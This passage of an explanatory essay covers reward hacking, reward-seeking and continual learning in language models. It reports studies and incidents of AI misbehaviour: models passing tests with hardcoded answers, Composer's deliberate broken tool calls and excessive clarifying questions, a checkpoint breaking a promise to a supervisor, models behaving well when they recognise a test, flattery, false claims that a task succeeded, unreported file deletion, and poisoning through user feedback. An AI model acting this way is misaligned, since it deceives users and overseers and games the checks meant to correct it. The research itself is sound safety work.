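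Javed doubts that developers could add these algorithms to an existing model instead of training a new one. The experiments of 2026 show that existing models can learn at least a few new skills in sequence. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this may not last through many updates. Kongsilp also tried adapters designed to protect earlier learning, but models that judged their own work still declined, though this may have been because they learned bad lessons. None of these experiments gave each weight a learned step size, so they don't test Javed's claim directly. A direct test would add learned step sizes to an existing model and compare it with one that had used them from the start, which for a large model would mean paying for a second pretraining run.

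## Whether the reward measures what people want

Learned step sizes might help a model keep its old skills, but the reward still determines which behaviour training strengthens. The reward comes from a test suite in the practice repository, while at the customer's site it would come from what the customer does after seeing the model's work.

A test suite grades consistently, but it checks only whether the code gives the expected results on the inputs it tests. Suppose the tests call the broken function with twelve different inputs. The model can pass by repairing the function, or by adding twelve lines that each return the expected answer for one input. If an honest attempt passes 20% of the time, and 2% of attempts use the shortcut, which always passes, then shortcuts make up about 9% of the passing attempts. If training simply made the model imitate the passing attempts, and honest attempts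 got no better, each round would multiply the odds of a shortcut by five. The share of attempts using the shortcut would rise from 2% to 9%, 34%, 72% and 93% over four rounds.

The customer cares whether the program works, so the customer's reaction is closer to the purpose of the job than a test result is. Large batches average out the random noise in these reactions, but they don't correct a preference that most users share. If 55% of users approve of an accurate answer and 65% approve of a flattering one, more data makes it more certain that training will favour flattery. The model's choice of words can also change how a user reacts, but it doesn't affect whether a program passes a test suite.

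### Shortcuts in training environments

Suppliers of training environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important quality standard. These suppliers need many rounds of revision to get a grader right.

Models differ in how readily they learn shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers prepared about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to apply exploits learned on one problem to others. In fine-tuning experiments,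 OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the exploits much more readily.

A shortcut matters more if learning it also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two studies from 2025, one by Anthropic, in which training on open reward hacking increased misbehaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Developers can reduce the effect by telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The reward no longer contradicts the instructions, although the model may still generalise badly.

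Anthropic published further evidence in August 2026. Models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. A boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers writing the expected test results into its program, concludes that a grader would probably catch this, and writes proper code instead.

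The coding model's work is good, so its developers have no reason to correct it. They would see a problem only if the grader were absent or the model thought the grader wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, including Meinke, therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks, using about 20 million tokens for each copy. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have assumed that users also liked comprehensions and written them to please users. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences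 rules out that explanation.

The measure of reward-seeking is:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite)

Here R is the share of the model's programs that have feature f, such as comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader rewards. The researchers mostly used log-odds, ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), in place of R, because a share already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

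To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. That version's training had been the least successful, and the original model already favoured the grader.

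They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now well out of date. The run trained only for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints favored the grader more on average, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises.

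The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
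|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so documents about finishing tasks made little difference, while documents about honesty changed its behaviour almost completely. This would be expected if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded only the finished task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

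Reward hacking seems to make a model more sensitive to the grader in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap rose less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on the environments OpenAI used.

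### Why variety might encourage reward-seeking

Companies buy many different environments partly so that skills will carry over to new work. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model of training, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each such trick at most 100 times. But working out what the grader checks, and then doing it, is useful in every environment, so training can still reinforce that strategy up to 10,000 times.

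In the simplified model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

But sincerely trying to do what the user asked is also useful in all 100 environments. Variety therefore favours both sincere effort and reward-seeking over tricks that work in only a few environments. If the graders reward what users want, variety doesn't favour either strategy over the other. Training favours reward-seeking over sincere effort only where a grader is wrong. A faulty grader is therefore worse than a waste of computing power, because it rewards the model for paying attention to the grader instead of the task.

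Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

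The test covers 20 models. These are some of the results, including figures that InternetUA reported:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
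| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All of these companies rely on reinforcement learning, so it evidently doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. The scores don't show what OpenAI and Anthropic did differently. The two companies may have had better graders, trained directly against cheating, or both.

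A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward-seeking model behaves well if it thinks a grader is checking for cheating, and it is likely to think so during a safety test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 recognised that a choice between satisfying users and satisfying a grader was a test, and wrote the code that users preferred. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

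Cheating also depends on what an agent has just read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing another agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work).

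None of these agents' weights changed during the experiments. A model that learns from its notes during deployment could therefore learn to cheat from another agent's record, and training on those notes might then make the cheating permanent.

### Composer's two hacks

Cursor's coding agent Composer shows how reward hacking works when the reward comes from real users. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

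Cursor's model Composer calls tools to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a negative reward.

Composer learned this even though discarding an example doesn't directly reinforce anything. On hard tasks, valid calls often led to failure, and training made them less probable. It never lowered the probability of broken calls in this way. Since the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 100%, broken calls would become more probable as the other options became less so.

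Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

The second hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, so it could avoid losing reward by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. If, for example, an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and loses 1 when the user rejects it, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2. Asking a question earns 0, so it is the better choice.

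The same kind of incentive teaches Cursor's Tab model when to stay silent, and Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The mistake was that the incentive never reversed, so Composer could still increase its reward by asking another question, however rarely it edited anything. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall while monitoring that share and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

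### Approval is easier to earn than benefit

Composer's hacks wasted some of their users' time, but a model that learns from approval can also learn to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

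OpenAI published its own account of the failure in early May. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It considered the ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but noted that they can favour agreeable answers.

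OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and in A/B tests the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a flattering model will do well on both if users like flattery.

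In a 2024 study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models, now long out of date, on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users. When a booking failed, for example, a model could earn approval by telling the user it had gone through.

In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. Suppose half of all users normally approve of an answer, and manipulation raises this to 90% among the vulnerable 2%. Average approval then rises from 50% to 50.8%, which would look like an improvement. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, a company would need about 61,000 interactions with each version to detect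 the change.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

User feedback can reward failure even when the model has not learned to deceive anyone. In Kongsilp's customer service test, simulated customers thanked the model for work it had not done.

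Current models still show some sycophancy. On Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are ways of steering users against their own interests. These tests don't show whether training on user feedback caused this behavior.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit any part of the system, from the way Cursor collects data to the way it turns the data into a reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas a simulation just gives a cheating model a higher score. Each attempted hack can therefore help reveal a flaw in the system, much as a bug report would.

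If the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but such a reward is hard to find.

Composer's reward hacks only partly support the claim. A user whose agent kept making broken tool calls would probably have noticed that the task was not getting done. But Cursor discarded those examples, so any complaints about them had no effect on training. A user who was asked a clarifying question saw only that question, which might well have been sensible. Engineers noticed the problem with these questions from the editing rate across all users.

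Real use also let Cursor compare the reward with several other measurements, such as how often Composer edited code and how often users sent a dissatisfied reply. A hack that raises one measurement will often change another. Developers can monitor several measurements in simulation too, but only real use includes complaints from customers who return the next day.

The claim is most convincing when users notice harm quickly. A broken build usually becomes obvious within about an hour, and the programmer has good reason to undo the edit. The claim is much weaker for a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, because the edit stays in the codebase all that time and scores well on Cursor's measure. And when users enjoy the behaviour, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery, their reactions reward it. Users exposed the flattery within days, but mainly by posting examples in public, while the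 ratings used to train the model had encouraged it.

Published complaints give some idea of what users notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites that programmers use, and had a language model sort them into overlapping categories. About 43% describe an agent doing more than it should have, 17% describe destructive actions such as deleting files, and only 1.2% mention tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports. Tampering with tests may be rare, but a weakened test that still passes is also much harder to notice than a deleted file, so the low figure is poor evidence that users would catch this kind of cheating.

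### Consequences and opinions

Silver and Sutton prefer rewards from the world to rewards from experts. They argue that if an expert rates actions before anyone has seen their effects, the model cannot discover strategies the expert underrates. They point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play. Human raters might have marked down some of its moves, but AlphaZero could learn them because it was rewarded for winning.

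GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings came from real users during deployment, but people usually rate an answer just after reading it. Someone who gets enthusiastic advice to leave a job will rate it before resigning. By Silver and Sutton's own standard, that rating is a prejudgement, even though it comes from the person the advice will affect. A programmer who keeps an edit for a month, by contrast, has had time to see its consequences. The useful distinction is therefore whether the signal comes before or after the effects, and deployment can supply either.

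Their essay is not always this strict. Its list of signals that could serve as rewards includes exam results, error rates and energy consumption, but also "likes" and visits. Likes and visits are measured consequences in the world, but they can be the wrong signals to maximise because a model can increase both without benefiting anybody.

Silver and Sutton argue that the reward should change as people discover its faults. In their version of a familiar thought experiment, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function of an AI with the goal of making paperclips, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people setting goals for one another and revising them when somebody games the system. Cursor made similar revisions when it began to penalise broken tool calls and changed the reward for edits.

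This kind of correction needs a signal more reliable than the reward it corrects. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's satisfaction. That would work well for an exercise plan that leaves the user exhausted, because the user feels the effect and has no reason to like it. It would work badly for a health assistant that had learned to reassure people about symptoms they should take to a doctor. Those users might be very satisfied for months, and their satisfaction would increase the reward for reassurance.

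## What changes when a released model keeps learning

A health assistant that tells ill people they have nothing to worry about is dangerous whether or not it keeps learning, but continued learning can make the failure harder to investigate. If the model's weights are fixed, its developers can load the same model, repeat the conversations that went wrong and measure how often it gives bad advice. If it has kept learning, the version they examine may behave differently from the one that gave the advice.

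### What fixed weights make possible

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a safety evaluation as a sequence in which an evaluator tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report stays valid until the next version because users get the model that the evaluator tested. If the model learns during deployment, it keeps changing, and the report no longer describes the model people are using.

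Fixed weights also let investigators reproduce a fault. The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident with Claude Mythos 5 would have shown little about the original behavior if the weights had changed in between.

A developer can also withhold a bad version. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than they were about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*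 (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain also said development has to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Cancelling a release protects customers, but the company's own systems are still at risk if staff keep using the model.

OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra's planned successor therefore seems to have become more capable but worse at staying within scope. If OpenAI had tested only capability, the results would have supported releasing it.

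For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported jailbreak tests, a new set of alignment tests, and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Cursor has only about five hours for each version of Composer. Jackson and colleagues name only one test suite, CursorBench, and don't mention any tests for deception or for exceeding a user's instructions.

If Cursor released a version every five hours, it could fit a lot of automatic testing into that time by using more computers, but human testers can't work that fast. The main warning before the sycophantic GPT-4o update came from human testers. An outside evaluator who needed three weeks to examine a version could cover only about one in a hundred.

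Fast updates also let Cursor replace a bad version within hours, whereas OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Each version of Composer stays fixed while people use it, so Cursor tests the same model that its customers get. The Oxford group's hypothetical CodeBot, by contrast, would change during a test.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. The developer compares every version with the one before it and blocks any whose refusal rate has dropped by more than two points. With an update every five hours, the model goes through 144 updates in 30 days. All of them pass, but the refusal rate falls to 83.6%.

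If the developer compared each version with the one that passed the original safety tests, they would notice the decline after about 20 updates, or a little over four days. Testing each update more carefully wouldn't help much, because with 1,000 test requests, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two versions by about 0.6 points, which hides a real change of 0.1 points.

The total also depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by 0.1 points, 144 updates would typically move it by only 1.2 points (0.1 × √144).

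Users could push a model in one direction without meaning to. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, CodeBot refuses a request and the user replies that they are a security professional who needs help with a legitimate test. Most such users are telling the truth, and they are pleased when CodeBot then helps. If their satisfaction determines how CodeBot is updated, it will refuse less and less often.

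Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can weaken a model's safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned several families of models on a series of specialised subjects. Some training examples did much more damage than others, particularly those with high gradients, which cause large changes to the weights. These examples made the models behave more like pretrained networks again. Leaving them out preserved much more of the safety training, and the models still performed competitively on the new subjects.

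The same paper describes a "safety basin", a region of possible weights in which small changes leave the model safe. After training on high-gradient examples, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a narrow basin, so a small further change could make it unsafe. A model near the edge of its basin might answer test questions just as well as one in the middle. Developers have to test many slightly altered copies of a model to find out how close it is to the edge, and according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, this takes too much computation to do throughout training.

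There is less evidence of drift during actual use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this number as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it depends on how varied the agents' experiences are. Large general assistants can't provide better evidence while their weights are fixed. The clearest case of drift in a released product is probably the steep fall in Composer's editing rate.

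The Oxford group proposes a limit on how far a model may move from its tested version before it needs retesting. A limit on the average change could miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model goes from complying with 1% of those requests to complying with 99%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on those requests is about 4.5, which is very large, but the average over all requests is only 0.000045.

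The group also proposes monitoring the network's internal features. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse, they could check them after every update and might see damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods assume a fixed network, and a model might stop refusing even if those features stayed intact. Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a model could learn to interpret a request differently, so that the request no longer triggers a refusal.

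Frequent testing creates its own problem, because a model that learns from the tests might learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that machine learning students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". To avoid this, a developer who tested a model while it was learning would have to keep the test conversations out of its training data.

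### Whether models should learn after release at all

In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Dario Amodei suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to make them safe. Millions of copies of a model encounter many different situations, but they all have the same weights, so, he said, "the alignment is a constant thing." He doubted that continual learning was necessary. He was sceptical about an international agreement to avoid it, but didn't think the idea was hopeless. In the same month, however, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

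Such an agreement would be hard to write because it would have to state whether Cursor's five-hour cycle counts as continual learning, and how that differs from training a new model on user data every month. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post from June 2026, also predicts that open models with no limit on their learning will appear once the technique is widespread. If those models were much more capable, companies would be under pressure to match them.

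Silver and Sutton argue that fixed systems have risks too, because they may not adapt to changes such as a pandemic or an equipment failure. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. People could also gradually correct a mistake in its reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues long-term goals on its own, and an agent that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

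A developer can also correct a model with fixed weights by training and testing a new version. Learning during deployment could make the correction much faster, but it would also let a bad lesson spread before anyone had examined it.

Some change is desirable because laws, social norms and people's knowledge of a model's faults all change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, expresses the balance as a quantity that training should reduce:

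L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how poorly the model satisfies current preferences, R measures how far it has moved from earlier versions that behaved well, and M is an optional term that gives credit for drawing on a record of past preferences. The weights λ and γ set how much R and M count. The model will be slow to respond to a change in the law if λ is high, but can drift if λ is low.

The incentives of a job could also change a model's values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how people can become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. Before release, a developer can remove training environments that reward such behaviour, but afterwards customers decide what work the model does, and therefore what it learns from.

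The post also predicts that models will reflect on their goals, for example when being helpful conflicts with being honest. A model that kept its conclusions after a session could act on them in every later job, and copies that shared updates could pass those conclusions to one another. This part of the argument is speculative, and the post notes that other researchers disagree about what would trigger such changes.

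According to the post, all these risks are much more serious if updates are unlimited and hard to interpret. It favors learning that stores lessons as readable text and keeps the model close to the version developers tested. Developers could then read the lessons for warning signs and might correct faults sooner than they can now. For weight updates, the post suggests repeating some character training (training that aims to give a model stable values) throughout deployment.

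According to the post, companies may keep agents with unlimited updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots. Customers would use the same model the company had tested, but anything learned after that would reach them only in the next snapshot.

### Users as a source of training data

When a model learns from all its users, some may deliberately teach it bad behavior. According to Transformer, bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated every time a user gave feedback.

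Large batches dilute an attack on common behaviour, but they give less protection to rare behaviour. Suppose one in a million of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests involves an obscure software library. Honest users would provide 400 examples a day. An attacker who made 2,000 requests a day about the library would provide 83% of the library's examples, but only 0.0005% of all requests. The attacker could accept every suggestion that contained a security flaw and reject the rest. Because Tab learns from its own suggestions, this would work only if it already occasionally suggested flawed code.

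When a customer fine-tunes a model today, the developer can check the whole dataset at once. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could instead give a model that keeps learning one item at a time, which would make the attack much harder to detect. Users could also supply dangerous information that the developer had deliberately left out of pretraining. If the model stored what it learned as text, a filter could at least check it.

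Sutton described a related danger to Patel. An AI might send copies of itself to study different subjects, then add what they learned to its own mind. Sutton warned that "you can lose your mind this way", because the imported knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals. Beren Millidge has proposed a central model that absorbs lessons from many specialised agents, and it would face the same problem. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied their teammates' cheats, which suggests that bad lessons can come from sources that aren't malicious.

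Continued learning could also harm honest users, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. A model that trained on one company's code might reproduce it for a competitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, whereas a developer can delete a document that the model looks up.

Restoring an older checkpoint only partly removes a conversation's influence on a model that keeps learning. If a customer asked in June for the removal of a conversation from March, the developer could restore a checkpoint from before the model trained on it and repeat the later updates without it. But the data for those updates would consist of users' reactions to models that had already trained on the conversation.

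Consent also gets more complicated. A privacy setting, like the ones OpenAI applies to ChatGPT data, records one user's choice, but an agent that manages that user's email also reads messages from clients and colleagues, who may never have agreed to anything. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent in their account of training Composer on real use.

Nathan Lambert is more worried about what companies would do with such data. Transformer quotes his warning that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's own AI could lead to "dystopian outcomes" and compares this with social media feeds. Given companies' present incentives, he would rather they didn't offer continual learning to the public.

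### A separate model for each customer

If each customer had a separately updated model, one customer's data couldn't reach another through the weights. An attacker could no longer corrupt everybody's model by opening an account, and a single model wouldn't have to suit customers with different preferences. Consent would be somewhat simpler, since a company could decide what its own model learned from, although its staff and clients might still object.

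*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a scenario in which companies pay for models that keep training on their code, internal documents and public Slack messages. Such a model might know more about the company than any employee. But the provider would lose the savings from serving many users with one model.

Storage would add to the cost. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Saving a checkpoint every five hours would take about 245 terabytes a year for one model and 245 petabytes for a thousand. Adapters would need far less space. Transformer compares the size of one to a short phone video. A customer could also remove an adapter to return to the model the developer tested.

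Testing costs would be harder to keep down. If a thousand customers each had their own model, updated every five hours, there would be 4,800 new versions a day. Each version would have fewer users to notice a fault, and one customer's complaint would provide little information about the other customers' models.

A dishonest employee would have much more influence over a model trained only on their company's data than over a shared model. In a company with a thousand programmers who each make 2,000 requests a day, one programmer would supply 0.1% of the data, which is 200 times their share of Tab's requests.

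A separate model may also serve its customer in ways that harm other people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. The student's feedback would reward the agent for deceiving the teacher, who had no say in its training. A debt collector's model could learn to mislead debtors if this brought in more money.

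If such a model caused harm, investigators would have to work out whether the fault came from the developer's training, what the model learned from the customer, or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learns during deployment. Those logs would help investigators find the source of the fault, but they could also contain the private information that a separate model was meant to protect.
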